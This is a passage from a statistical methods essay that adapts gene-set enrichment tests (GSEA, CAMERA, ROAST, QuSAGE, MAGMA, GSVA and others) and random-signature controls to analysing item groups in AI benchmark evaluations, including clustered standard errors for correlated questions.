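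The competitive methods had the opposite problem. They found about 5–15% of sets significant in every dataset before correction for multiple testing, and few of those remained significant after it. Geistlinger and colleagues suggest relaxing or skipping the correction when the aim is to rank candidates for further study. CAMERA's default setting similarly gives up strict control of false positives to gain power, by assuming a correlation of only 0.01 in every set. For a set of 100 genes, that gives a VIF of 1.99, about a third of the VIF at a correlation of 0.05. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* used both correlations in its tests.

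Competitive methods did better at putting relevant sets near the top. Geistlinger and colleagues compared each method's ranking with a separate ranking of the sets by relevance to the disease, based on experiments and published literature. The competitive methods' rankings were closer to the relevance ranking for both types of data and both collections of gene sets. Over-representation analysis did about as well as the best method, even though it wrongly assumes that genes are independent.

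This is weaker evidence than a test against known answers, because the relevance ranking partly reflects which genes researchers have already written about. The scoring may also have favoured competitive methods. Sets with tied results all received the lowest rank in the tie, which penalizes a method that gives many sets the same very small p-value.

Other comparisons have had different results. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 of them. One found self-contained tests more sensitive, even with small samples, while another found that neither kind was clearly better at ranking relevant sets. Mubeen and colleagues also cite a study in which globaltest reported fewer significant sets than competitive methods did. They suggest that differences in set size and in the proportion of genes that differ may explain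 the contradictions.

### Random groups as a control

Even a real association may have nothing to do with what a group is supposed to measure. Cancer researchers often use mice or cultured cells to identify a gene signature, a set of genes whose activity marks some biological process. If the signature predicts how long patients survive, they conclude that the process matters in human cancer.

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) applied this reasoning to three signatures with no plausible link to cancer. The signatures marked the effect of laughter after a meal, the location of skin cells, and social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast-cancer patients.

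They then compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 were not significantly better than random genes at predicting survival, and 11 did worse than the median random signature. More than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes were significant at the 0.05 level. The two largest published signatures had 714 and 1,345 genes, and every random signature of either size was significant.

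The common cause was cell division. Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from 131 genes, and 58% of the genes in the data were correlated with it. Adjusting for the index removed almost all the association with survival, for both published and random signatures. Removing known cell-division genes from a signature didn't solve the problem, because so many other genes carried the same information.

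*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the associations for the three unrelated signatures were modest, that the method ignored whether higher expression meant better or worse survival, and that Venet and colleagues tested the three on only one group of patients. The last point is fair for those three examples, but Venet and colleagues repeated the wider comparison with a second group of patients and a second measure of outcome. In all four analyses, at most 40% of the published signatures did better than the top 5% of random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* also supports the result, with 48,000 random signatures tested on the original patients.

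The problem varies in severity by disease. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* cites later work that found it outside breast cancer. For pancreatic cancer, however, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a search through more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those remained significant in a fourth. Requiring significance in several groups is a much stricter standard than Venet and colleagues used, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

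Overall capability could play the part of cell division in AI evaluation. This is an inference from the genetic studies, and it depends on how strong the *general factor* is, meaning the common dimension on which most items correlate across models. Suppose each item's score has a correlation r with overall capability, and the items are otherwise unrelated. The mean score on m items then has a correlation with capability of

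r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r²).

If r is 0.3, the correlation between the mean score on random items and overall capability is 0.71 for 10 items, 0.89 for 40 and 0.95 for 100. The mean of 100 random items will therefore predict most things that overall capability predicts. This also helps explain why larger random signatures did better in the breast-cancer data. If a model's score on 100 "planning" items predicts its success at hacking tasks, researchers have learned little about planning until they compare that result with predictions from 100 random items.

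To run the control, the evaluator draws perhaps 1,000 random groups of equal size from the other items, computes the same statistic for each, and reports how many do at least as well as the real group. The random groups should copy the real group's structure. If the real group has eight passages with five questions each, each random group should too. Otherwise the control will lose the correlation between questions on the same passage, as item-label shuffling does.

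The items being compared also need to match in difficulty. A group that a model already passes 95% of the time has little room to improve, and could seem to lag behind the rest of the suite for that reason alone. Geneticists face similar confounding. *Genome-Wide Gene-Set Analysis Approaches in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* warns that competitive tests are vulnerable to factors like linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of nearby stretches of DNA to be inherited together.

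An evaluator can also adjust for capability directly, as Venet and colleagues did for cell division. The evaluator estimates capability from items outside the group, then tests whether the group predicts anything beyond that estimate. Removing the items that seem most dependent on general ability would probably fail, as removing the cell-division genes did.

### Which decisions suit each test

A self-contained test suits decisions in which a change in one group matters regardless of how the other groups changed. If a new model refuses fewer requests for help with weapons, the decline is just as dangerous when scores on the rest of the suite fell too. A competitive test could miss this decline, because no group stands out when all of them get worse by the same amount. But a self-contained test that finds no significant change doesn't show that the model is safe, since the group may be too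 small or its items too correlated to reveal a decline. The evaluator should also report a confidence interval for the change and decide in advance how large a decline would block the release.

A competitive test is better for choosing which groups to investigate, or for claims about a specific skill. When all 25 groups in a suite have improved, a developer may want to know which improved by an unusual amount. Someone who added chemistry papers to the training data needs to show that chemistry scores rose more than scores in other subjects, since extra training of any kind might have raised every score. The same comparison could help detect leaked test questions, since scores on them should rise more than scores on similar questions that didn't leak.

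The result of a competitive test also depends on what else is in the suite. Goeman and Bühlmann cite a description of such testing as a "zero-sum game", in which one set gains significance only as others lose it. If a developer adds 500 mathematics items to a suite and the new model is much better at mathematics, its history score will look like a relative decline even if it hasn't changed. Evaluators who publish competitive results should therefore list the items in the comparison and keep them fixed across models.

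Tian and colleagues recommend running both tests and giving priority to sets that rank high in both, because the tests have different weaknesses. Correlation can produce false positives in their competitive test, while their self-contained test can favour large sets when many genes differ. In an evaluation suite, a group that is significant only in the self-contained test may have changed along with the rest of the suite. If a group is significant only in the competitive test, the evaluator should first check whether it stayed the same while other items changed, and then whether the test accounted for correlation.

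## How gene-set scores and tests are computed

Some gene-set methods give a p-value for the difference between two conditions, and others give every sample its own score. If each model is treated as a sample, most evaluators have too few independent samples for several of these methods.

### GSEA

In GSEA, the analyst first gives each gene a ranking score, r, for how strongly its expression differs between two conditions. The default is the signal-to-noise ratio, which *Microarray-based gene set analysis* defines as the difference between the two means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. The analyst then lists the genes from the highest r to the lowest and goes down the list keeping a running sum, which rises at each gene in the set and falls at every other gene. For N genes in total and m in the set, the steps are

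gene in the set: +|r|ʷ / (total of |r|ʷ over the set);

gene outside the set: −1/(N − m).

The exponent w is usually 1, and *Ranking metrics in gene set enrichment analysis* gives the formula in that form. The upward steps and the downward steps each add up to 1, so the running sum always ends at zero. Its largest deviation from zero is the *enrichment score*.

Suppose there are ten genes and the set contains those at ranks 1, 3 and 8. Their absolute ranking scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which total 4.0.

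| Rank | r | In the set? | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Yes | +0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.6 | No | −0.143 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Yes | +0.300 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.9 | No | −0.143 | 0.514 |
| 5 | 0.5 | No | −0.143 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.2 | No | −0.143 | 0.229 |
| 7 | −0.3 | No | −0.143 | 0.086 |
| 8 | −0.8 | Yes | +0.200 | 0.286 |
| 9 | −1.1 | No | −0.143 | 0.143 |
| 10 | −1.5 | No | −0.143 | 0.000 |

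The enrichment score is 0.657, at rank 3. Subramanian and colleagues call the set members up to that rank, here the genes at ranks 1 and 3, the *leading-edge subset*. In cancer cells with a mutated p53 gene, they examined three signalling pathways with high or nearly high scores. The leading-edge subsets had 16, 11 and 13 genes, and four genes were in all three, which suggested a common cause. An evaluator could check in the same way whether gains in "planning" and "scheduling" come from the same few items.

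The preliminary version of GSEA used equal steps (w = 0), which would lower the score in the example to 0.524. Equal steps gave high scores to some sets whose members clustered in the middle of the list, where genes barely differ between conditions. One such set had a p-value of 0.023 with equal steps and 0.54 with weighted ones. Equal steps also penalized sets in which only some of the genes respond. In *Supporting Text*, the technical supplement to the GSEA paper, a set of 40 genes that p53 activates was significant only with weighting. But weighting can let a few genes dominate the score. In the example, the gene at rank 1 accounts for half of the total rise. *SomaModules* also lists exponents of 1.5 and 2 as options, which would make the imbalance worse.

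To judge significance, the analyst shuffles the sample labels, ranks the genes again and recalculates the score, usually 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores with the same sign as the original score that are at least as extreme.

That requires the original measurements. With only the ranked list, the analyst can shuffle the genes instead, but this ignores correlation, which makes the test more lenient. Of the 120 ways to place three genes among ten ranks, 24 give a score of 0.657 or more, so the example's score is unremarkable even by this test.

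Small sets reach high scores by chance more often than large ones. The analyst therefore divides each score by the average of that set's shuffled scores with the same sign. If that average were 0.40, the *normalized enrichment score* would be 0.657/0.40 = 1.64. A formula can give this average when steps are equal and the analyst shuffles genes, but *Supporting Text* explains that the formula is inaccurate for weighted steps and shuffled labels, partly because correlation reduces a set's effective size.

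The last step corrects for testing many sets. Suppose 5% of the positive normalized scores in the real data are 1.64 or higher, compared with 1% in the shuffled data. The estimated *false discovery rate*, the share of such results that are false positives, is then 1% / 5%, or 20%. The preliminary version instead limited the chance of even one false positive. It found no significant sets in a comparison of cells from men and women, whereas the revised version correctly identified the genes on the Y chromosome.

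The *GSEA FAQ*, from the GSEA-MSigDB team that maintains the software, recommends a false discovery rate cutoff of 25% when the analyst shuffles sample labels, because the aim is to find hypotheses for further study. It recommends 5% when the analyst shuffles genes instead.

GSEA-MSigDB's *GSEA User Guide* recommends two practices that would apply equally to AI evaluations. The first is to average repeated measurements of the same sample, which correspond to repeated runs of one model. The second is to combine multiple measurements of the same gene, because duplicates can inflate the score. Near-duplicate questions could similarly inflate an item group's score.

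### CAMERA

CAMERA, Wu and Smyth's test, needs no shuffling. It estimates the VIF from the data and uses it to widen the standard error.

To estimate the correlation, the analyst first removes the effect of the treatment. In a study with two conditions and four samples in each, the analyst subtracts each gene's mean in a condition from its four measurements there. This leaves eight residuals per gene. The four in each condition must add up to zero, so the eight contain only six independent pieces of information, and six is the *residual degrees of freedom*, d. CAMERA converts the eight residuals into six independent ones and divides them by the gene's residual standard deviation, so that every gene has the same variance.

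It then adds up the residuals across the genes in the set. If Sⱼ is the total of the jth residual over all m genes,

VIF = (S₁² + S₂² + … + S_d²) / (md).

If two genes both have the residuals 1 and −1, the totals are 2 and −2 and the VIF is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. If one gene has 1 and −1 and the other has −1 and 1, the totals and the VIF are all zero.

The formula works because squaring a total multiplies each gene's value by itself and by every other gene's value. The products of genes with themselves add up to md, and the products of different genes add up to d times the sum of their correlations. Dividing by md gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For a set of 100 genes, using the formula avoids calculating 4,950 correlations.

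CAMERA also needs a statistic for each gene. It uses a *moderated t-statistic*, in which the gene's estimated variance is partly an average over all genes, because a few samples can make a gene look misleadingly precise. After converting these statistics to z-scores, it compares the mean in the set with the mean outside:

T = (z̄ in the set − z̄ outside) / (s √(VIF/m + 1/(N − m))),

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the z-scores. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* writes the numerator differently, but it is the same quantity. Without the VIF, this would be an ordinary two-sample t-test.

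Suppose 40 items in a suite of 1,000 have a mean z-score 0.5 above that of the rest, with s equal to 1 and ρ equal to 0.05. An ordinary test gives T = 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.002. Correcting for the VIF of 2.95 lowers T to 1.8. CAMERA compares T with a t-distribution that has d degrees of freedom, to allow for error in the estimated VIF. When d is 6, the p-value is about 0.12.

A second version of CAMERA uses ranks. The standard rank-sum test replaces each statistic with its rank among all N genes and adds up the ranks of the m genes in the set. If the genes are independent, the variance of this sum is m(N − m)(N + 1)/12. CAMERA uses a larger variance when the genes in the set are positively correlated. Ranks are slightly less affected by correlation than the original statistics, and a few extreme genes can't dominate the sum.

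The table shows the power of both versions in Wu and Smyth's simulations, or how often they detected a real difference at the 5% level. The set had 100 genes, and each condition had four samples. Wu and Smyth added 22 samples from a third condition to increase d from 6 to 27. Shifts are in log₂ units, so 0.10 is a rise in expression of about 7%.

| ρ | Genes that differ | Shift | Power, d = 6 (z-scores / ranks) | Power, d = 27 (z-scores / ranks) |
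|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.66 |

When all 100 genes shifted, a correlation of 0.05 reduced the power from 0.59 to 0.45 even though the shift was twice as large. The last row is puzzling because a shift of 0.25 in a quarter of the genes averages about 0.06, so the power should be lower than in the third row. One of the entries may be a misprint.

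The 22 extra samples weren't part of the comparison, but they raised its power by making the estimates of variance and correlation more precise. In an evaluation, other models could similarly help estimate the correlation between items, provided those models make errors in similar patterns.

Estimating the VIF reduces power when the genes are independent. In the first row, CAMERA had a power of 0.59 at d = 6, compared with 0.72 for an unadjusted test on the same kind of statistic. But CAMERA can still detect strong effects in highly correlated sets. When Wu and Smyth compared the basal-like subtype of breast cancer with five others, the top-ranked set had 580 genes and an estimated correlation of 0.039, which gives a VIF of about 24. Its p-value was still close to one in a billion.

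CAMERA treats genes outside the set as independent of one another. This assumption is reasonable for gene data because the average correlation across all genes is close to zero. It also worked in a simulation in which Wu and Smyth divided the whole genome into correlated pathways whose positive and negative correlations largely offset each other. Benchmark items, however, may all be positively correlated if a general factor affects them. A shared rise or fall would then largely cancel out when the evaluator subtracts the mean of the other items from the mean of the set, but the estimated variance inflation factor (VIF) would still include it, which could make the test too cautious. Subtracting each model's overall score before estimating the correlation should help.

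CAMERA also assumes that measurements are roughly normal, which may hold for pass rates over many attempts but does not hold for single scores of 0 or 1.

### The default correlation of 0.01

A VIF estimated from few samples is imprecise. Its standard deviation is roughly the VIF times √(2/d), so with d = 6, a VIF of 5.95 has a standard deviation of about 3.4. With one model before retraining and one after, d is zero and the VIF can't be estimated.

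CAMERA is part of limma, a widely used package for analysing gene expression. The package originally estimated a separate correlation for each set, but it now assumes a correlation of 0.01 in every set unless the user asks for an estimate, as *RNA-seq analysis is easy as 1-2-3 with limma, Glimma and edgeR* explains. The developers describe this as a compromise. Estimating the correlation controls false positives rigorously, but it can lower the ranking of sets of closely co-regulated genes, which are often the ones biologists can interpret.

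The objection is that the fixed value increases power but no longer strictly controls the error rate. If the true correlation is 0.05 in a set of 100 genes, a test that uses the fixed value at a nominal rate of 5% will give a false positive about 26% of the time, compared with 42% for a test that assumes independence. If the genes are independent, the fixed-value test's false positive rate is about 0.6%.

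Much of the extra power comes from treating the correlation as known. One example supplied with limma has three samples per condition and a set of 20 genes that truly differ. The estimated correlation is 0.008, almost the same as the default, but the p-value is 0.022 with the estimate and 0.0003 with the default. The standard errors are nearly equal, but the p-values differ because fixing the correlation removes the allowance for error in estimating it, so the test no longer uses a t-distribution with only four degrees of freedom.

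With a fixed inter-gene correlation ρ, an analyst can run CAMERA on a list of gene statistics without the original samples. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* did this, but used estimated correlations where the full measurements were available. An evaluator with only two models could likewise use a fixed ρ with the differences in their item scores, and report how large ρ would have to be for the result to lose significance. This threshold is more informative than a single p-value based on a default ρ from genetics.

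### Directional and non-directional statistics

CAMERA's usual statistic is directional, and so is GSEA's by default, because GSEA places increases and decreases at opposite ends of the ranked list. Users can instead rank genes by the absolute value of r, which puts large changes in either direction at the top.

Gains and losses don't cancel out in a non-directional statistic, but noise also increases it. The absolute value of a z-score averages about 0.8 even when nothing has changed, so the analyst has to compare the result with that figure or with other genes, not with zero. Raw absolute changes are also larger for items with fewer attempts, because their scores are noisier.

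Correlation matters less for some non-directional statistics, such as the mean squared z-score. If two z-scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.05, their squares have a correlation of 0.05², or 0.0025. For 100 such items, the VIF is 5.95 for the mean z-score and about 1.25 for the mean square. However, the mean square has less power when all the changes are small and in the same direction.

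An analyst who knows the expected directions in advance can use them. GSEA-MSigDB recommends putting genes expected to rise and genes expected to fall in separate sets. *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies* describes sets that record the direction and size of each gene's change in an earlier experiment. In a safety suite, an evaluator could reverse the sign for harmless prompts, so that a positive change always means more refusals and the group mean measures caution instead of accuracy.

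### ROAST, QuSAGE and MAGMA

ROAST is a self-contained test for studies with too few samples to shuffle. It removes the effects of other variables from each gene's data and treats the remaining numbers as an arrow in a space with several dimensions. It then applies the same random rotation to every gene's arrow and recalculates the set's statistic. The rotation preserves the angles between the arrows, and therefore the correlations between genes. *Roastgsa* (Caballé-Mestres, Berenguer-Llergo and Stephan-Otto Attolini, 2023) presents a package that combines this procedure with several set statistics.

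The number of rotations is unlimited even with few samples. *The immune contexture of hepatocellular carcinoma predicts clinical outcome* used 10,000 rotations to test whether the mean t-statistic for markers of each type of immune cell differed from zero. *Proteome-transcriptome alignment of molecular portraits achieved by self-contained gene set analysis* notes that ROAST can test for upward, downward or mixed changes. ROAST works with small samples but relies on normally distributed errors, so it too would be a poor fit for single scores of 0 or 1.

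QuSAGE, the method from *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression*, estimates the size of the change. For each gene, it calculates a probability distribution for the difference between the conditions. It combines these into a distribution for the set's mean difference, then widens that distribution by a factor of the square root of the VIF. The analyst can use it to get a confidence interval, or to compare two sets or two groups of patients. Comparing the distribution with zero gives a self-contained test, and comparing it with the mean change in other genes gives a competitive one. An evaluator could use such a distribution to report that refusals of weapons requests fell by four percentage points, with a 95% interval from one to seven.

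The QuSAGE researchers tested their VIF on hepatitis C patients who had not yet begun treatment. They randomly split the patients into two groups 10,000 times and tested a set of immune-response genes each time. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, they found a false difference in 68.5% of the splits when they ignored correlation, 2% with CAMERA's VIF and 5.2% with their own. The variances of these genes differ widely, which favours QuSAGE. Across 186 other pathways, both corrections tended to be too cautious, CAMERA's more so.

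MAGMA, which de Leeuw, Mooij and colleagues (2015), in *MAGMA*, introduced, is for studies that link differences in people's DNA to a disease or trait. It first calculates a p-value for each gene and converts it to a z-score that is higher for stronger associations. The z-scores have no direction, so the test measures only how strongly a set is associated with the trait. MAGMA then fits a regression across genes:

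z = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the gene is in the set, otherwise 0) + error.

The competitive test checks whether β₁ is above zero. For a self-contained test, MAGMA uses only the genes in the set and checks whether their average is above zero. The errors of neighbouring genes are correlated, so MAGMA uses *generalized least squares*, a form of regression that uses the full correlation matrix to give less weight to overlapping evidence. If two genes have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent of both, the third gets 49% of the weight in the average of the three, and the other two get about 26% each.

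CAMERA needs only the average correlation in each set, while MAGMA needs the correlation for every pair. De Leeuw and colleagues could estimate the pairwise correlations from the DNA of 4,611 people, and others can use a reference sample of people with similar ancestry. Most evaluators have far too few models to estimate them, but they might assume a simple structure, such as one correlation for all pairs of questions on the same passage and zero for all other pairs.

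Regression can adjust for other possible explanations of a result. By default, MAGMA adjusts its competitive test for gene size and related properties. An evaluator could similarly add each item's difficulty, length and answer format to the regression, instead of matching the comparison items on those properties, and then test whether group membership still matters.

De Leeuw and colleagues also simulated a trait in which randomly chosen DNA variants explained half the variation, so no gene set had a special role. The competitive test kept false positives near 5%, but the self-contained test gave significant results much more often, as it should when many sets contain genes that affect the trait.

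### Scores for single samples

Other methods give each sample a score for each set without comparing two conditions. Frost's *Reconstruction Set Test (RESET)* describes this as turning a matrix of samples and genes into a smaller matrix of samples and sets. For an AI evaluation, the result would be a table of each model's score on each item group. Bioconductor, a genomics software repository, distributes a package with four common methods.

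The simplest gene-set score is the combined z-score. The analyst standardizes each gene by subtracting its mean over all samples and dividing by its standard deviation. A sample's score for a set of m genes is the sum of its z-scores for those genes divided by √m. If the genes were independent, this score would have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 genes and an average correlation ρ of 0.05, the standard deviation is 2.4, so a score of 2 is within one standard deviation of the mean and can't be read as a normal z-score.

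PLAGE also standardizes the genes, but then finds the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation within the set. This component gives the most weight to genes that vary together, which may help if their shared variation reflects the process of interest. But if an item group has five near-copies of one question and five unrelated questions, the component will consist almost entirely of the near-copies. The sign of a PLAGE score is also arbitrary, so a higher score may mean lower expression. Toro-Domínguez, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Benchmarking single-sample gene set scoring methods for application in precision medicine* that this is why PLAGE scores were negatively correlated with those of similar methods.

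*Single-sample GSEA* (ssGSEA) ranks the genes within one sample by their expression and takes a running sum down the list. The score is the total of the running sum's values at every position, rather than their maximum. This works poorly on items marked 0 or 1, because all the items a model passes are tied. Pass rates would break some ties, but easy items would still rank near the top for almost every model, so the score would partly reflect how easy the group is.

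*Gene set variation analysis* (GSVA) addresses this by first comparing each gene's expression with that gene's own distribution across the samples, so a gene doesn't count as high just because it is always active. GSVA then ranks the genes within each sample and uses a running sum to compute a score between −1 and 1.

Frost classes ssGSEA and GSVA as competitive because they compare genes inside and outside the set, and PLAGE and the combined z-score as self-contained because they use only the set's own genes. Frost also warns that users can compare such scores between samples for one set, but not between sets. A model with a GSVA score of 0.4 for chemistry and 0.2 for law isn't necessarily better at chemistry than at law.

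Of these four methods, only PLAGE uses the correlation between genes in the set. Ignoring this correlation need not cause false positives when the scores are tested. If an analyst compares the scores of 20 treated and 20 untreated patients with an ordinary t-test, the variation in scores between patients already includes the effect of the correlation. This works only with enough independent samples.

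### When a score depends on the other samples

A GSVA score depends on which samples are in the dataset. Suppose a model passes an item 60% of the time. That result counts as high if nine of the ten other models do worse, and low if nine do better. If the result shifts from high to low in this way across a whole item group, the score can change from positive to negative even though the model's answers are identical.

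*Extending gene set variation analysis with a reference dataset to stabilize scores* (Towle-Miller, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for medical studies. If most samples come from patients, the disease shapes the baseline GSVA uses, and abnormal activity becomes hard to detect. The paper's version, rsGSVA, estimates each gene's distribution from a separate reference dataset, so a sample's score stays the same when researchers add or remove other samples. In the paper's tests, rsGSVA had about as much power as ordinary GSVA under ideal conditions and gave stable scores on subsets of the data.

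The problem is worst in small datasets. Toro-Domínguez and colleagues scored subsets of 376 patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease, and compared these scores with those from the full dataset. Agreement fell markedly for GSVA and the combined z-score with fewer than about 37 patients, and for PLAGE with fewer than about 75. Most of the 18 methods they tested gave nearly the same scores even with three patients. Evaluations of fewer than 37 models are common, so a method that standardizes across models could give unstable results.

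*Robust and efficient annotation of cell states through gene signature scoring* (2026) found a similar effect in single-cell studies, which measure expression in each cell separately. Many of their scoring methods subtract the expression of control genes, and the choice of controls depends on which cells the analyst includes. Scores differed more between samples when the researchers scored each sample separately, so they recommend scoring all cells together. This makes the scores in one study comparable, but the scores can still change when new data arrive. A fixed reference is more suitable for a leaderboard that adds models every month. Its maintainers could choose a panel of models, publish their item scores and standardize every later model against them. Once most new models pass nearly every item, they would need to replace the panel and recalculate the old scores.

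The single-cell study also shows why a useful score is weak evidence that every gene belongs in its set. The researchers replaced genes in a 100-gene cancer signature with random ones, and all but one method still separated cancerous from healthy cells well when only about 15 of the original genes remained. Similarly, an item group could predict which models are strong even if most of its items had nothing to do with its label.

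### The methods compared

Replicates in the table are independent samples, such as separately trained models, not repeated runs of one model.

| Method | Input | Statistic | Null hypothesis | Correlation within the set | Replicates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSEA | Full matrix, or a ranked list | Maximum of a weighted running sum | Hybrid | Kept if the analyst shuffles sample labels, lost with shuffled genes | About 7 per condition to shuffle labels |
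| CAMERA, estimated ρ | Full matrix | Difference in mean z-score or rank | Competitive | Estimated as one average per set | A few, but more give a better estimate |
| CAMERA, fixed ρ | Full matrix, or one statistic per gene | Same | Competitive | Assumed, 0.01 by default | None if the gene statistics are available |
| ROAST | Full matrix | Usually the mean t-statistic | Self-contained | Kept by rotating all genes together | A few |
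| QuSAGE | Full matrix | Distribution of the mean difference | Either | Estimated, allowing for unequal variances | At least 2 per condition, preferably more |
| MAGMA | DNA data, or p-values with a reference sample | Regression coefficient | Either | A value for every pair of genes | Usually thousands of people |
| Combined z-score | Full matrix | Sum of z-scores divided by √m | None until the analyst compares scores | Ignored | About 40 samples for stable scores |
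| PLAGE | Full matrix | First principal component | None until the analyst compares scores | Used to set the weights | About 75 samples for stable scores |
| ssGSEA | One sample | Total of a running sum | None until the analyst compares scores | Ignored | None |
| GSVA | Full matrix | Running sum after comparing each gene with its distribution | None until the analyst compares scores | Ignored | About 40 samples for stable scores |
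| rsGSVA | One or more samples and a reference dataset | Same as GSVA | None until the analyst compares scores | Ignored | None beyond the reference dataset |

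## Where correlation comes from in AI evaluations

Geneticists estimate correlation from their samples, and most evaluators have too few independent models to do the same. But evaluators usually know how their items came to be related. They know which questions share a passage, which scores are repeated attempts at one task, and which grader marked the answers. This knowledge can partly make up for having too few models.

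### Four kinds of dependence

Each kind of dependence weakens a different conclusion.

| Source | What tends to go right or wrong together | Conclusion it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Items from one cluster, such as a passage | One model's scores on those items | How the model would do on new items |
| Repeated answers to one item | One model's attempts at that item | How the model would do on new items, but not how it does on these |
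| Models from one family | Several models' scores on the same items | How other models would do, or what a training method achieves |
| A shared grader | Grades for many items and models | Whether the grades match the quality of the answers |

Suppose a developer gives four versions of a model five attempts each at 200 questions about 40 passages, and one language model grades all 4,000 answers. A claim about one version's reading ability depends on 40 passages, and a claim about the training method depends on at most four models. If the grader makes a systematic error, it may affect all 4,000 grades.

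### Differences between models are not sampling error

If the models that pass one item in a response matrix also tend to pass another, the models differ in something that both items measure. This correlation doesn't show how precisely the suite has measured any one model.

Suppose half the models in a study pass each item with a probability of 40%, and the other half with a probability of 80%. Any two items then have a correlation of 0.17 across models, because the stronger models tend to pass both. For 100 items, this correlation gives a VIF of 17.5 and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which measures how much scores vary from one model to another. An evaluator needs that figure for a claim about models in general. For a claim about one of the stronger models, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, if the evaluator drew the items independently.

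For one model's score, the relevant correlation is between that model's own results on different items. A model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it, so its score depends heavily on which passages the evaluator chose.

### Clustered standard errors

The usual starting point for this problem is a paper by a researcher at Anthropic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For n independent questions with scores s₁ to sₙ, the naive standard error of the mean score s̄ is √(Var(s)/n). When questions come in clusters, Miller adds a term for the pairs within each cluster:

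SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, in both orders. A pair's product is positive if the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the naive standard error remains.

Adding up the deviations in each cluster and squaring the totals gives almost the same result. Suppose a model averages 60% and each passage has five questions. When it answers all five correctly, the deviations add up to 2, and the square is 4. When it answers three correctly, they add up to zero. If the questions were independent, the squares would average 5 × 0.24 = 1.2, so an average well above 1.2 shows that the model's results depend on the passage.

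CAMERA also squares totals, but it needs several independent samples. Miller's method needs only one model because it treats the clusters as replicates, so it can't work for a group whose items all come from one passage. In that case, the deviations from the group's mean add up to zero, and the formula gives a standard error close to zero however uncertain the score is.

Miller compared naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

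| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 707 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

For MGSM, the VIF is 1.88², or 3.53. With ten versions of each problem, 1 + 9ρ = 3.53, so ρ is about 0.28. Ten versions of a problem provide as much information as 2.8 independent questions, and translating every problem into a hundred more languages would not raise the effective number of independent questions above about 890. This standard error applies only to new problems in the same ten languages, and an evaluator who wants to generalize to other languages has a sample of only ten languages.

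The large gap between the two reading tests is partly due to cluster size, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. The correlations also differ. Using the average cluster sizes, ρ is about 0.54 for DROP and 0.09 for RACE-H, though both figures are probably too high because the clusters vary in size. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a correlation from one reading test will hold for another.

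### Comparing two models on clustered questions

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each question. Let dᵢ be that difference and d̄ its mean. The paired clustered standard error is

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄) ),

where the sum again covers pairs in the same cluster, but now also includes each question paired with itself.

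Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by the fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third because of an arithmetic error. The error carries over into the paper's estimate that an evaluator needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. With the correct variance, the evaluator needs 727.

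Both figures assume independent questions and no randomness in the answers. If the score differences had MGSM's VIF, a suite would need about 2,570 questions, though the VIF may be much smaller for differences than for raw scores.

An evaluator can use the same formula for a self-contained test of one item group by restricting the sum to that group's questions. For a competitive test, the evaluator also calculates the standard error for the rest of the suite. If no cluster has questions in both the group and the rest, the two errors are independent, and the variance of the difference between the group and the rest is the sum of the squared standard errors. These tests extend Miller's method. They need only two models and make no assumption about ρ.

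### Repeated answers to the same question

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often ask it more than once. Let x be the model's true pass rate on a question. For K answers to each of n questions, Miller gives the variance of the mean score as

(Var(x) + average variance of a single answer / K) / n.

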